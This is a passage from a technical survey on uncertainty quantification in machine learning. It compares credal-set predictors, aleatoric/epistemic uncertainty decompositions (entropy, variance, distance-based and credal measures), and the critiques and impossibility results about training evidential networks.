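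To turn the five networks' outputs into a credal set, we drop their weights of 1/5 and decide which other distributions to include. A *box* includes every distribution that keeps each label's probability between the lowest and highest values the networks gave it. Here the limits are 0.2 to 0.7 for cat, 0.1 to 0.7 for dog, and 0.1 to 0.4 for fox. The *convex hull* includes only mixtures of the five outputs. The box is larger. It contains (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), which makes fox the most likely label, while no mixture of the five outputs does.

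Credal predictors also differ in where the candidates come from. The credal wrapper starts from an ordinary deep ensemble, and credal Bayesian learning updates several priors and likelihoods side by side. Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the differences produced by random starts mostly reflect the randomness of training. In their method, CreDRO, each network trains on the highest-loss examples in every batch, and the share it keeps differs from network to network. With five networks the shares are 50%, 62.5%, 75%, 87.5% and 100%, so the candidates represent different guesses about how many hard cases the model will meet in use. Training five networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, took 6,568 seconds, compared with 6,260 for an ordinary ensemble.

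A more statistical criterion is *relative likelihood*, the probability a model gives to the training data divided by the probability the best model gives. A model is plausible if this ratio is at least a threshold α, similar to the criterion in the chest pain study of Senge and colleagues. For a coin that has landed heads once and tails once, every chance of heads from 0.013 to 0.987 is plausible at a threshold of 0.05. For the worn coin, the range at the same threshold is 0.461 to 0.539. Neural networks have too many possible weight settings to search this way, so one approximation trains an ensemble and stops each member at a different likelihood.

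*Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026) uses a single trained network. The method adds a constant t to the network's score for one label, on every input, and finds how far t can go in each direction before the relative likelihood drops below α. If t can range from −0.4 to 0.5 for "cat", a cat probability of 0.5 becomes an interval from 0.40 to 0.62. This requires only the network's scores, so Hofman and colleagues could apply it to CLIP, which matches images with text, and TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables, where retraining an ensemble was not feasible. But because the range of t is the same for every input, the interval depends only on the network's original probability. Two inputs with the same label probabilities get the same intervals even if only one is familiar, though a second-order prediction is supposed to tell them apart.

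Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, avoid this by computing plausibility separately at each input. The network converts the new input to features, and every training example receives a weight between 0 and 1 according to how close its features are. Adding up the weights by class gives evidence eₖ, with total e, and a local estimate p̂ₖ = eₖ/e. The credal set is every p with

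KL(p̂ ‖ p) ≤ log(1/α) / e

With two units of evidence split evenly between two labels, this gives the same interval as for the coin tossed twice. As the evidence approaches zero, the set grows to include every distribution. The method depends on the quality of the features, because an odd input whose features resemble those of ordinary inputs still gets a small set.

Löhr and colleagues compared seven credal predictors on distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images, which belong to other classes. The score is the probability that, in a random pair with one image from each dataset, the CIFAR-100 image gets the higher epistemic uncertainty estimate. Their own method scored 0.931, the credal wrapper and CreDRO 0.918, credal Bayesian learning 0.867 and decalibration 0.859. On blood-cell images with increasing corruption, the credal sets from their method grew clearly as accuracy fell,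 while those from the other methods barely grew.

### What a set can express, and what it costs

A flat distribution implies definite probabilities, even though it looks like ignorance. For the fresh coin, Beta(1, 1) gives two heads in a row a probability of 1/3. Jeffreys' prior, another standard choice for someone with no information, is Beta(½, ½) here and gives 3/8. A set containing every possible coin allows any probability from 0 to 1.

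Manchingal and colleagues base much of their case for credal sets and related tools on this difference. They argue that a Bayesian must assign definite beliefs even without evidence, and that an arbitrary prior can bias what a model learns for a long time when data are scarce. They are wrong to complain that Jeffreys' prior changes with the parametrisation, since Jeffreys designed it not to. The complaint does hold for flat priors, because a prior that is flat in θ is not flat in θ².

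Sets also suit evidence that points to a group of labels. If a blurred picture rules out a cat but doesn't show whether the animal is a dog or a fox, a single distribution must divide the remaining probability between the two. The random-set networks in Manchingal (2025), *Epistemic Deep Learning*, output degrees of belief for groups of labels as well as single labels, and these beliefs define a credal set. Ten labels have 1,013 groups of two or more, so the networks use only a small selection of them.

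In a driving simulation by Löhr and colleagues, an agent plans from recorded data and can take either a short route with a 27% risk of a crash or a long, safe one. While the records contained no crash, a cautious agent using the best single estimate put the risk at zero and took the short route. An agent using a credal set never crashed. With a threshold of 0.05, its set still includes a crash probability of 0.45 after five safe crossings of a dangerous spot. But the experiment did not include an agent with a second-order distribution. Starting from a flat prior, that agent would put the risk at 1/7 after five safe crossings, so the result supports representing second-order uncertainty more than it supports using sets to do so.

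Some evidence suggests that sets work better than distributions. Wang and colleagues report a score of 90.6 out of 100 on the CIFAR-100 test for a deep ensemble's mutual information, and 91.6 for the credal wrapper, which builds its set from the same kind of ensemble. The gain is small and may come as much from the different uncertainty measure as from the set. The set also adds computing time. Running five networks on the test images took about 2 seconds, but finding the highest and lowest entropy in each set took 124 seconds for boxes and 308 for convex hulls.

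A set loses information that a distribution keeps. The worn coin's interval does not distinguish between 0.461 and 0.5, though the tosses favour 0.5 by a factor of about twenty. Adding networks to an ensemble can widen the box around its outputs but never shrink it, so the box's size depends partly on how many networks were trained.

Using a set doesn't avoid arbitrary starting points either. A learner that starts with every possible Beta prior will never learn anything about a coin, because after any number of tosses, some prior is strong enough to keep the predicted probability of heads near 1. Relative likelihood avoids this problem by using no prior, but it requires choosing a threshold α. For the worn coin, raising α from 0.05 to 0.5 narrows the interval to 0.481–0.519.

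Averaging a distribution gives a forecast, while a set needs an extra rule to produce one. For the cat, dog and fox picture, averaging the five outputs gives (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Minimising the worst-case log loss over the box instead gives the member with the highest entropy, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which favours no animal.

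## How is a second-order prediction turned into two numbers?

Flagging doubtful cases requires numbers to sort by, and a distribution over label probabilities is hard to sort. Most methods therefore reduce Q to one number for aleatoric uncertainty and one for epistemic uncertainty. There are several ways to do this, and they can rank the same predictions in opposite orders.

### Splitting entropy and splitting variance

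The usual split follows from the log loss. If the true label distribution is θ and the forecast is θ̄, the expected loss is −Σ θₖ log₂ θ̄ₖ. Adding and subtracting Σ θₖ log₂ θₖ turns this into H(θ) + KL(θ ‖ θ̄), where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ θₖ log₂(θₖ/θ̄ₖ). Now average both sides over Q. Each θₖ on the left averages to θ̄ₖ, so the left side becomes the entropy of the average forecast:

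H(θ̄) = E_Q[H(θ)] + E_Q[KL(θ ‖ θ̄)]

The average entropy is the aleatoric part. The last term, the mutual information, is the average divergence of the candidate predictions from their mean.

Variance splits in a similar way. Code a yes-or-no label as 1 or 0, so that its variance is θ(1−θ) when θ is known. The average of θ(1−θ) over Q is θ̄ − E[θ²], and E[θ²] equals θ̄² plus the variance of θ. Rearranging gives

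θ̄(1−θ̄) = E_Q[θ(1−θ)] + Var(θ)

with the aleatoric part first and the epistemic part second.

Three beliefs about a coin show how the two splits behave. The first is the flat belief about the fresh coin. The second puts half its weight on a 0.1 chance of heads and half on a 0.9 chance, as when two networks strongly disagree. The third puts half its weight on a chance of 0 and half on a chance of 1, as for a coin that has either two tails or two heads.

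| | Flat from 0 to 1 | Half on 0.1, half on 0.9 | Half on 0, half on 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric, entropy (bits) | 0.721 | 0.469 | 0 |
| Epistemic, entropy (bits) | 0.279 | 0.531 | 1 |
| Aleatoric, variance | 1/6 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Epistemic, variance | 1/12 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

The total is the same in every column, at 1 bit or a variance of 0.25, because all three beliefs average to 0.5.

For an ensemble, the averages run over its members. The average forecast of the five networks that disagreed about the cat, dog and fox picture has an entropy of 1.485 bits. The entropies of their individual forecasts average 1.291 bits, which leaves 0.194 bits of mutual information.

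### Should total ignorance score highest?

The table has an odd feature. Somebody who knows nothing about a coin gets an epistemic score of 0.279, while somebody who has ruled out every coin except two gets the maximum score of 1. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, made this their main objection to mutual information. They set out conditions that they thought any measures should meet:

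- No uncertainty is negative.
- Epistemic uncertainty is zero when Q puts all its weight on one point.
- Epistemic and total uncertainty are highest when Q is flat over the whole simplex.
- Spreading Q out without moving its mean never lowers epistemic or total uncertainty. (In the strict version, it always raises them.)
- Moving Q towards the center of the simplex without changing its spread never lowers aleatoric or total uncertainty, and in the strict version always raises them.
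- Moving Q anywhere without changing its spread leaves epistemic uncertainty the same.

Mutual information fails the third condition. Under a flat prior, which Bayesians often use before they have any data, the larger share of the uncertainty is aleatoric, although Wimmer and colleagues expected nearly all of it to be epistemic.

The usual reply is that mutual information is meant to capture disagreement among the candidates, and how much the learner would gain from resolving it. Someone who learns which of the two extreme coins is on the table can predict every toss. Learning the exact bias of a fresh coin often leaves its tosses hard to predict, because most of its possible biases leave the outcome uncertain. The value of information is also higher for the extreme coin, since the earlier bettor, who could see one toss before staking 1 unit, would gain a third of a unit on the fresh coin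 but a full unit on a coin with two identical faces. Wimmer and colleagues accept that the numbers are mathematically correct and conclude that mutual information measures conflict rather than ignorance.

The third condition also conflicts with the strict form of the fourth, so no measure can satisfy both. If we start with the flat belief and replace each possible coin θ with a two-headed coin with probability θ and a two-tailed coin otherwise, the mean stays the same and the belief ends up split evenly between 0 and 1. This belief is a spread-out version of the flat one, so the strict form of the fourth condition requires it to score higher, but the third condition forbids this. Under the weak form, the two beliefs would have to score the same.

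In a December 2023 paper on variance measures, Sale and colleagues describe the third condition as hard to satisfy and "not without controversy". They also correct the original critique's claim that mutual information fails the fourth condition. Mutual information is the average divergence of θ from the mean of Q. For a fixed mean, this divergence is a convex function of θ, so spreading Q around that mean can't lower the average. The example from Wimmer and colleagues moves from an even split between 0.45 and 0.95 to the flat belief. This shifts the mean from 0.7 to 0.5, so the fourth condition doesn't apply.

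Wimmer and colleagues are right about the last condition. A flat belief on the interval from 0.3 to 0.7 has a mutual information of 0.039 bits. Shifting the interval to 0.45–0.85 raises this to 0.043 bits, although the width is unchanged. Total and aleatoric uncertainty fall with this shift, while epistemic uncertainty rises. Their paper gives 0.08 for the second interval, about twice the correct value.

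They also object that total uncertainty depends only on the mean of Q, so it doesn't reflect how much the learner knows. This isn't a fault for an agent that must act immediately, because such an agent needs only the mean.

Another objection is to the assumption that the two parts add up to the total. Suppose a learner has no data, and that total and epistemic uncertainty share a scale and are both at their maximum. If the parts add up, the aleatoric part must be zero, although the coin may well be noisy. Wimmer and colleagues infer that the difference between total and epistemic uncertainty is at best a lower bound on the true noise. Defenders of the entropy split can answer that its aleatoric term is only an average over the learner's beliefs, like the 0.721 for the fresh coin.

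Wimmer and colleagues also tested ensembles of ten networks and Laplace approximations. They trained on growing shares of two image datasets, from 1% to 100%. They expected the aleatoric estimate to approach its final value from below, but in three of four cases it started high and fell. When they shrank images to 3 × 3 pixels, accuracy fell sharply, but the epistemic estimate mostly stayed very low.

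In another test, classifiers trained to tell tall rectangles from wide ones were given shapes closer and closer to a square. The ensemble's aleatoric estimate rose, as it should for an ambiguous shape. With the Laplace approximation, most of the added uncertainty was epistemic. Both methods used the same formulas, so the difference came from how each one produced Q. Changing the formula can't correct a Q that doesn't reflect what the model knows.

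### Other losses, and one label at a time

The derivation above works for any proper scoring rule if the Bayes risk, written H_ℓ(θ), replaces the entropy, so users can choose a measure that matches the loss in their application. Changing the loss doesn't give total ignorance the highest epistemic uncertainty, however. With any loss that is zero when a certain forecast is right, the belief split evenly between 0 and 1 has no aleatoric part, so its epistemic part equals the total. The flat belief has the same total, but some of it is aleatoric, so its epistemic part is smaller.

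Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, apply these definitions to each label separately, as a yes-or-no question, and then add up the results. Variance has no direct meaning for a label such as "cat", but it does for "cat or not". With squared error as the loss, the epistemic part for each label is the variance of its probability across Q. For the five networks this gives:

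| | Cat | Dog | Fox | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Total variance | 0.250 | 0.210 | 0.160 | 0.620 |
| Aleatoric part | 0.222 | 0.166 | 0.144 | 0.532 |
| Epistemic part | 0.028 | 0.044 | 0.016 | 0.088 |

"Cat" has the most total uncertainty, but the networks disagree most about "dog", so more training examples of dogs are the most likely to help. You can't see this from the mutual information alone, which is a single number, 0.194 bits. In a medical example from Sale and colleagues, five networks classified tumors from scans. On one image, the networks had almost no epistemic uncertainty about melanoma but a lot about lung cancer and lymphoma, so a hospital could ask an expert to label more examples of only those two diseases.

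The variance measures also satisfy the last condition on the list, since moving a distribution does not change its variance, but they still fail the third. The December 2023 version lets a user give each label a weight, for example because missing one disease is worse than missing another. The weights change which forecast has the highest aleatoric uncertainty. With weights of 2, 1 and 1, it is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) rather than (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

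In practice, variance does about as well as mutual information on standard benchmarks. Sale and colleagues trained ensembles of five networks and used each epistemic measure to pick out images from a different collection. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance, variance scored 0.882 against 0.895 for mutual information in one comparison, and 0.761 against 0.760 in another. These results suggest choosing variance for its properties or its label-by-label detail, rather than for better detection of unfamiliar images.

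### Distances and pairs

In their paper on distance-based measures, Sale and colleagues define uncertainty using reference cases instead of a loss. A prediction has no epistemic uncertainty if it puts all its weight on one point of the simplex, no aleatoric uncertainty if it puts all its weight on the corners, where one label is certain, and neither if it puts all its weight on a single corner. They measure each kind of uncertainty, including the total, as the distance from Q to the nearest prediction without it.

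They measure distance with the Wasserstein metric, which is the least amount of work needed to turn one distribution into another, counting how much weight moves and how far. The results reduce to short formulas:

- Total uncertainty is 1 minus the largest average probability.
- Aleatoric uncertainty is 1 minus the average of each candidate's largest probability.
- Epistemic uncertainty is half the smallest average absolute difference, summed over the labels, between the candidates and one fixed distribution.

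For a coin, the epistemic formula gives the average distance from the median of Q. This is 0.25 for the flat belief, 0.4 for the split between 0.1 and 0.9, and 0.5 for the split between 0 and 1. The flat belief still doesn't get the highest value, but Sale and colleagues no longer require it to. They replaced Wimmer and colleagues' condition with one under which an even split between the corners has the highest epistemic uncertainty of any prediction without aleatoric uncertainty.

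The epistemic measure stays the same when Q moves without changing its spread, and all three measures have an upper limit of (K−1)/K for K labels. However, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty no longer add up to total uncertainty. If Q is split evenly between a 0.6 and a 0.9 chance of heads, total uncertainty is 0.25, aleatoric uncertainty is 0.25 and epistemic uncertainty is 0.15. The epistemic measure also satisfies only the weak form of the spreading condition, because spreading Q out can leave it unchanged. If Q starts evenly split between 0.4 and 0.6, moving half of the weight at 0.6 to 0.5 and the other half to 0.7 leaves the epistemic measure at 0.1.

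Schweighofer and colleagues proposed another alternative in 2023, partly so that total uncertainty would depend on all of Q. They replaced the divergence of each candidate from the mean with the average divergence between two candidates drawn independently. The flat belief then scores 0.721 bits, and the split between 0.1 and 0.9 scores 1.268. The split between 0 and 1 scores infinity, because each candidate gives zero probability to the label that the other gives probability 1. One overconfident network that gives a label zero probability is enough to make the score infinite.

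### Measuring a set

A credal set doesn't weight its distributions, so the usual approach takes extremes instead of an average. Total uncertainty is the highest entropy of any distribution in the set, aleatoric uncertainty is the lowest, and epistemic uncertainty is the difference. Credal methods that use this split must search every set for both extremes, which explains the extra computing time described earlier.

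For a coin about which nothing is known, the set of probabilities runs from 0 to 1. Its entropy ranges from 0 to 1 bit, so all of the uncertainty is epistemic, as Wimmer and colleagues wanted. The aleatoric value of 0 is then a lower bound on the noise, which fits their argument about adding the parts. The worn coin's interval of 0.461 to 0.539 has an epistemic value of only 0.004 bits. An agent that offers a single distribution always scores zero for epistemic uncertainty because it "pretends to have precise knowledge", as *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) puts it.

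This measure is far more sensitive to location than mutual information is. An interval from 0.4 to 0.6 scores 0.029 bits, while one of the same width from 0 to 0.2 scores 0.722. For two labels, the older generalised Hartley measure is not sensitive to location because it equals the width of the interval, so both intervals score 0.2. The aleatoric part is then the highest entropy minus this score. The interval from 0 to 1 still gets the maximum score.

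The size of the credal set, meaning its length for two labels, area for three, and volume for more, may be a simpler measure, but it can understate epistemic uncertainty when there are more than two labels. If a learner knows only that an animal is not a fox, the credal set is the whole edge of the triangle between cat and dog. That edge has zero area, so by this measure the learner has no epistemic uncertainty, just as if it knew the exact probabilities. Sale, Caprio and Hüllermeier (2023) found volume meaningful for two labels but much less so for more.

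Volume also depends on how the probabilities are written. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, move a credal set towards a corner of the triangle while keeping its area at 0.0225. When they redraw the same sets in log-odds, another standard way of expressing probabilities, the area grows from 0.76 to 2.2. Whether two inputs have equal epistemic uncertainty would then depend on whether one uses probabilities or log-odds.

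### Several measures from one loss

Alamri, Caprio and Brown argue that researchers should start by choosing a model and a loss, then derive the measures from them, rather than start with the dispute over conditions. They begin with *subjective risk*, the expected loss of a forecast when outcomes are drawn from the model's own beliefs rather than from the world. They use it to score the true distribution p by how badly p would predict labels drawn from the model.

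For a strictly proper loss (one that only the true probabilities minimise), the subjective risk of p under a candidate q is the lowest expected loss under q plus a divergence B(q, p). For the log loss, this is H(q) + KL(q ‖ p). Averaging over the candidates and separating the mean q̄ from the spread around it gives three terms:

average subjective risk = B(q̄, p) + E[B(q, q̄)] + E[H_ℓ(q)]

Alamri and colleagues call these terms *grounding*, *disagreement* and *entropy*. Suppose one candidate gives heads a probability of 0.1, the other gives 0.9, and the true chance is 0.7. Under log loss, disagreement is 0.531 bits and entropy is 0.469 bits, as in the table above, and grounding is 0.126 bits. Under squared loss, disagreement is 0.16, entropy is 0.09 and grounding is 0.04.

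So the entropy split and the variance split are the same identity with different losses. With squared loss on a numerical prediction, the epistemic part is the variance of the predicted means and the aleatoric part is the average predicted variance, which is the usual split for regression. With log loss on Gaussian (bell-shaped) predictions, the aleatoric part can be negative, so it can't be read as an amount of noise. For example, a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 has an entropy of −0.88 in natural-log units.

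This view also explains why mutual information changes with location. A loss's curvature determines how much a given gap between two forecasts counts. Squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, but the curvature of log loss at a probability u is 1/(u(1−u)), which grows without limit near 0 and 1. When the candidates are close together, mutual information in natural-log units is therefore roughly their variance divided by 2θ̄(1−θ̄). For the two intervals of equal width, this approximation gives 0.027 and 0.029, compared with exact values of 0.027 and 0.030.

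Alamri and colleagues prove that disagreement is unaffected by shifts only if the loss is quadratic. The last condition of Wimmer and colleagues therefore requires squared loss or a rescaled version of it. For two labels, these losses limit the penalty when the model expects something that practically never happens, though some users want that penalty to be unlimited.

The derivation does not settle which loss to use. It also does not cover the distance-based measures or the entropy measures for credal sets, and it does not support the pairwise version. Averaging over pairs adds a term that reflects the gap between the candidates' arithmetic and geometric means, and this term can become infinite. Grounding also has a more practical limit, because nobody can calculate it without knowing the truth.

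Alamri and colleagues avoid calling mutual information epistemic because nothing in its formula refers to learning, and Bickford Smith and colleagues object on similar grounds. In a simulation with known label probabilities, Alamri and colleagues trained a neural network on samples of increasing size, 100 times for each size. With few examples the network was overconfident, and more data brought its forecasts closer to the true probabilities but made them more uncertain. Logistic regression, which could only draw a straight boundary where the true one was curved, stayed too uncertain however much data it had. Networks with one or two units per layer were also too uncertain, but the excess vanished with wider layers. Counting all uncertainty that more data cannot remove as noise would therefore misclassify this excess.

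### What a choice of measure commits the user to

Consider two patients who might have a dangerous reaction to a drug. For patient A, the model gives equal weight to a 0% and a 10% chance of a reaction. For patient B, it gives equal weight to 40% and 60%. The epistemic scores are:

| Measure | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.052 | 0.029 |
| Variance | 0.0025 | 0.01 |
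| Distance-based | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Based on the number of wrong labels | 0 | 0.10 |
| Highest minus lowest entropy in the interval | 0.469 | 0.029 |

Mutual information and the credal measure rank patient A first, while the other measures rank patient B first. The measures also use different scales, so a threshold tuned for one is meaningless for another.

Mutual information gives a higher score to the gap between 0% and 10% than to the gap between 40% and 60%. Variance scores the second gap four times as high as the first, because it is twice as wide. A measure that counts wrong labels is unaffected by disagreement that doesn't change the most likely label. A credal measure requires no weights on the candidates, but a single extreme candidate can determine the score. With the distance-based measures, total uncertainty no longer consists of two shares.

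If we know the losses that a decision can lead to, we can apply the general definitions to them directly. Suppose a reaction is a loss of 20 units and withholding the drug is a loss of 1, so the doctor should withhold it when the chance of a reaction is above 5%. For patient A, the average forecast is 5%, so the expected loss is 1 whether or not the doctor gives the drug. Knowing the true chance would reduce the expected loss to 0.5, because the doctor could safely give the drug if the chance were 0%. Patient A's epistemic uncertainty is therefore 0.5 units. For patient B it is zero, because the doctor should withhold the drug whether the chance is 40% or 60%.

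## Can a model be trained to know how unsure it is?

Every measure in the last section takes Q as given, so it is only as reliable as Q. An evidential network has to learn Q by minimising a loss on labelled examples. Proper scoring rules make this work for ordinary probabilities, but learning Q is harder because the training data contain only labels, usually one per input, and no examples of a correct Q.

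### Two ways to score a belief

Suppose a coin has landed heads in 7 of 10 tosses, and a learner must choose a Beta distribution for the chance of heads by minimising a loss on those ten results. One option is to score every forecast θ separately and then average the scores over Q. Under the Brier score, a forecast θ has an average loss of 0.42 + 2(θ − 0.7)² on these tosses, so the average over Q is

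0.42 + 2(θ̄ − 0.7)² + 2 Var(θ)

Any spread in Q adds to the loss. The loss is 0.458 for Beta(7, 3), 0.424 for Beta(70, 30) and 0.42004 for Beta(7000, 3000). It is lowest when Q puts all its weight on 0.7, and this would still be true after ten million tosses with 70% heads. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) prove that this happens with every convex loss, including the log loss, because the loss of an average forecast is never higher than the average of the losses.

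The other option is to average the forecasts first and score only θ̄. Beta(0.7, 0.3), Beta(7, 3) and Beta(7000, 3000) then all score 0.42, so the loss does not favor any of them. The spread after training depends on arbitrary factors such as the network's starting weights.

Both failures occur in real training. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024), Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues trained small networks 40 times on the same 1,000 examples, changing only the random starting weights. When they averaged the scores over Q, the Beta parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. When they scored the average forecast instead, the parameters varied widely from run to run.

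### Adding a penalty

Evidential methods therefore add a penalty for straying from a flat distribution, usually λ × KL(Q ‖ flat), where λ is a number that the designer chooses. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out exactly what this produces when the loss is the log loss averaged over Q. If the true label probabilities at an input are ηₖ, the expected loss there is

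E_Q[−Σ ηₖ log θₖ] + λ KL(Q ‖ flat)

Apart from a constant, this equals λ times the divergence of Q from a distribution with density proportional to the product of the terms θₖ^(ηₖ/λ). The loss is lowest when Q is that distribution, which is a Dirichlet with parameters 1 + ηₖ/λ. A Bayesian with a flat prior would hold the same belief after seeing 1/λ labels in exactly the true proportions. The formula does not include the number of training examples.

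For a fair coin tossed without end, the correct answer is 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty and none of epistemic. The loss leads to these answers instead:

| Penalty weight λ | Learned belief | Standard deviation | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(1.5, 1.5) | 0.250 | 0.798 | 0.202 |
| 0.1 | Beta(6, 6) | 0.139 | 0.942 | 0.058 |
| 0.01 | Beta(51, 51) | 0.049 | 0.993 | 0.007 |

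The penalty resembles a Bayesian prior, but a Bayesian applies one prior to the whole dataset, so the prior's influence shrinks as data accumulate. This loss adds the penalty for every example, so the penalty's influence never shrinks. With a coin, a designer could set λ to 1 divided by the number of tosses and recover the exact posterior. No single λ works for photographs, since the training set may contain thousands of pictures that resemble one input and three that resemble another. Bengs and colleagues also point out that a designer who adjusts λ to the sample size is controlling the learner's uncertainty from outside.

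### How far the impossibility results reach

Bengs and colleagues (2022) set two requirements for a loss that trains second-order predictions. First, the learner's expected uncertainty should never rise as the sample grows, and should fall at some point. Second, with unlimited data, Q should shrink to a single point at the true probabilities. They give three theorems about losses averaged over Q. Without a penalty, a convex loss fails. With a penalty, a strictly proper loss that behaves smoothly near its minimum fails the second requirement if λ is too large. A strictly convex loss with a penalty fails the first if λ is too small.

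Shen and colleagues found a mistake in the proofs for large and small λ, which treat the entropy of a point mass as zero when it is minus infinity. With this corrected, the theorem about small λ no longer holds, because any positive λ gives a point mass an infinite penalty. The method still fails the second requirement for every positive λ, because the formula 1 + ηₖ/λ shows that Q keeps some spread however much data there is.

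The first requirement can also fail, for example with a fair coin. With λ = 0.1, the best belief after a single toss that lands heads is Beta(11, 1), which has a standard deviation of 0.077. After a million tosses, the best belief is close to Beta(6, 6), which has a standard deviation of 0.139, so the learner's uncertainty has increased with more data.

The simulation in the 2022 paper is harder to interpret. Bengs and colleagues computed the best Q for a fair coin at sample sizes from 10 to 100,000 and measured its entropy on a scale from 0 for a point mass to 9.97 for a flat distribution. With λ = 10⁻⁵, the entropy was 0 even after only ten tosses. As the sample grew, the entropy fell from 7.38 to 1.58 with λ = 0.1, and from 9.96 to 4.87 with λ = 10. For these larger values of λ, the entropy falls by about 1.66 bits with each tenfold increase in data, which is how fast an ordinary posterior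 narrows, and it depends almost entirely on the sample size divided by λ. One would expect this pattern if the simulation applied the penalty once per dataset instead of once per example.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) asked whether some other loss might work. Let L₂(R, k) be any loss that compares a reported belief R with the label k that occurred. If the learner's real belief is Q, the expected loss of reporting R is the average of Σ θₖ L₂(R, k) over θ drawn from Q. They call this a second-order scoring rule. It is proper if no report has a lower expected loss than the honest one, R = Q, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected loss.

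As with an agent that must act immediately, only the mean of Q matters, because the expected loss simplifies to Σ θ̄ₖ L₂(R, k). The same report is therefore best for both the fresh coin and the worn coin, so no loss that compares a belief with a single label can be strictly proper.

The theorem in the 2023 paper is meant to rule out ordinary properness too, under two sets of conditions. The first covers losses that change almost continuously with the report and are lower exactly when the report gives the observed label a higher average probability. The second covers losses that sometimes rank reports the opposite way, as losses that penalize concentrated beliefs can, and that treat mistakes between labels roughly alike. Some losses meet neither set of conditions, so Bengs and colleagues conclude only that there "seems to be" no suitable loss. The claim about the first group is too strong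 as stated. With two labels, the Brier score of the average forecast meets the first set of conditions, and it is proper because an honest report always ties for the lowest expected loss. But every other report with the same mean ties too, so the loss is useless for learning the spread.

They think the cause is that the learner predicts a distribution over probabilities, Q, but the loss compares Q with a label. Checking Q properly would take observed probabilities. They argue that such data cannot exist, because each input has only one true label distribution, and conclude that learning Q has to be Bayesian and start from a prior. Shen and colleagues reply that the result covers only losses that compare Q with a label. A network can also learn to match an already computed Q, for example one from an ensemble.

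### Testing evidential networks

Jürgens and colleagues propose judging a learned Q by comparing it with a *reference distribution*. This is the spread of predictions for the same input that would result from drawing many fresh training sets of the same size and training an ordinary classifier on each. For a fair coin, the share of heads varies from one set of 998 tosses to another with a standard deviation of 0.0158, almost exactly that of the worn coin's posterior.

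The reference distribution and a Bayesian posterior don't always agree. A two-headed coin gives ten heads in every set of ten tosses, so its reference distribution has no spread, while a Bayesian with a flat prior would hold Beta(11, 1). Jürgens and colleagues say that the reference distribution also depends on the network and the training procedure, and that it should not count as the true epistemic uncertainty. They treat it as what one might expect from a second-order model built in a compatible way. Outside a simulation, computing it requires collecting many new datasets.

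In their simulation, each input was a number x between 0 and 0.5, and the chance of label 1 was 0.5 + 0.4 sin(2πx), which ranges from 0.5 to 0.9. They used 100, 500 or 1,000 examples and estimated the reference from 100 resampled training sets. Without a penalty, averaging the loss over Q gave 95% intervals with almost no width. A penalty with λ = 0.01 widened them, but they still differed substantially from the reference intervals, especially for x above 0.5, where there were no training data. The distance from the reference stayed fairly large for every λ they tried between 0 and 0.5. One theorem in the paper establishes only that, for any data source, there is a mismatch for some λ and some input, which is a weak result. The simulation is better evidence, though it covers only one small problem with one input variable and a similar regression problem.

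Shen and colleagues ran the corresponding test on photographs, training four kinds of evidential network on increasingly large portions of CIFAR-10. Accuracy on new images improved, but the average mutual information hardly changed, as the formula predicts. The aleatoric estimates changed with λ, even though the images were the same.

They also compared how well the methods detect images from other collections, such as house numbers and clothing. The scores below are averages over four such collections, with mutual information as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. A score of 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

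| Method | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Trained on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential classifier of Sensoy and colleagues | 92.9 | 66.9 |
| Log loss averaged over Q, with a penalty | 94.3 | 70.6 |
| Evidence based on the density of features (PostNet) | 91.8 | 67.3 |
| Training on extra unfamiliar images | 76.0 | 70.6 |
| One network imitating an ensemble | 93.3 | 75.7 |
| One network imitating dropout samples | 87.8 | 58.8 |

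So evidential networks can detect unfamiliar images well even though their uncertainty has the wrong size. Shen and colleagues explain this by comparing them with energy-based detectors, which train a network to give large total scores to familiar inputs and small ones to unfamiliar inputs. In an evidential network, the sum of the Dirichlet parameters acts as this score. When they replaced the evidential loss with a simple squared error that pushes the parameters to the same targets, detection worked about as well. A smaller λ also always improved detection, presumably because it widens the gap between the sums for familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

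Researchers who propose evidential methods mostly defend them on practical grounds. The methods need little computation, and the researchers report very good results on detecting unfamiliar inputs, resisting deliberately altered inputs and choosing which examples to label. Jürgens and colleagues note that these tasks need only a ranking of inputs, so the uncertainty values can be wrong in absolute terms. Few of the researchers interpret the values as more than a ranking. This defence is fair for detecting unfamiliar inputs but weaker for choosing examples to label, because at the optimum the Dirichlet parameters have the same sum for every input that resembles the training data, whether the training set contained many similar examples or only a few.

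Other designs try to tie the evidence to the training data. PostNet computes the evidence for each label from the number of training examples with that label and how densely their features cluster around the new input's features. Shen and colleagues gave PostNet two-dimensional features so they could plot them, and found that the features of unfamiliar images were mixed in with those of familiar ones. On CIFAR-10, a related method, NatPN, averaged only 20 with mutual information as the measure, which is far worse than guessing, but 63 with the entropy of Q itself.

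Their remedy is to compute a meaningful Q first. They draw 100 random subsets, each with 80% of the training data, train an ordinary network on each, and then train one network to output a Dirichlet that fits the 100 predictions. Its epistemic uncertainty fell steadily as the training set grew, and it scored 94.9 on the CIFAR-10 test. Prediction still takes one pass, but training needs about as much compute as a very large ensemble. Imitation alone isn't enough, since in the table the network that imitated dropout did worse than most of the evidential ones.

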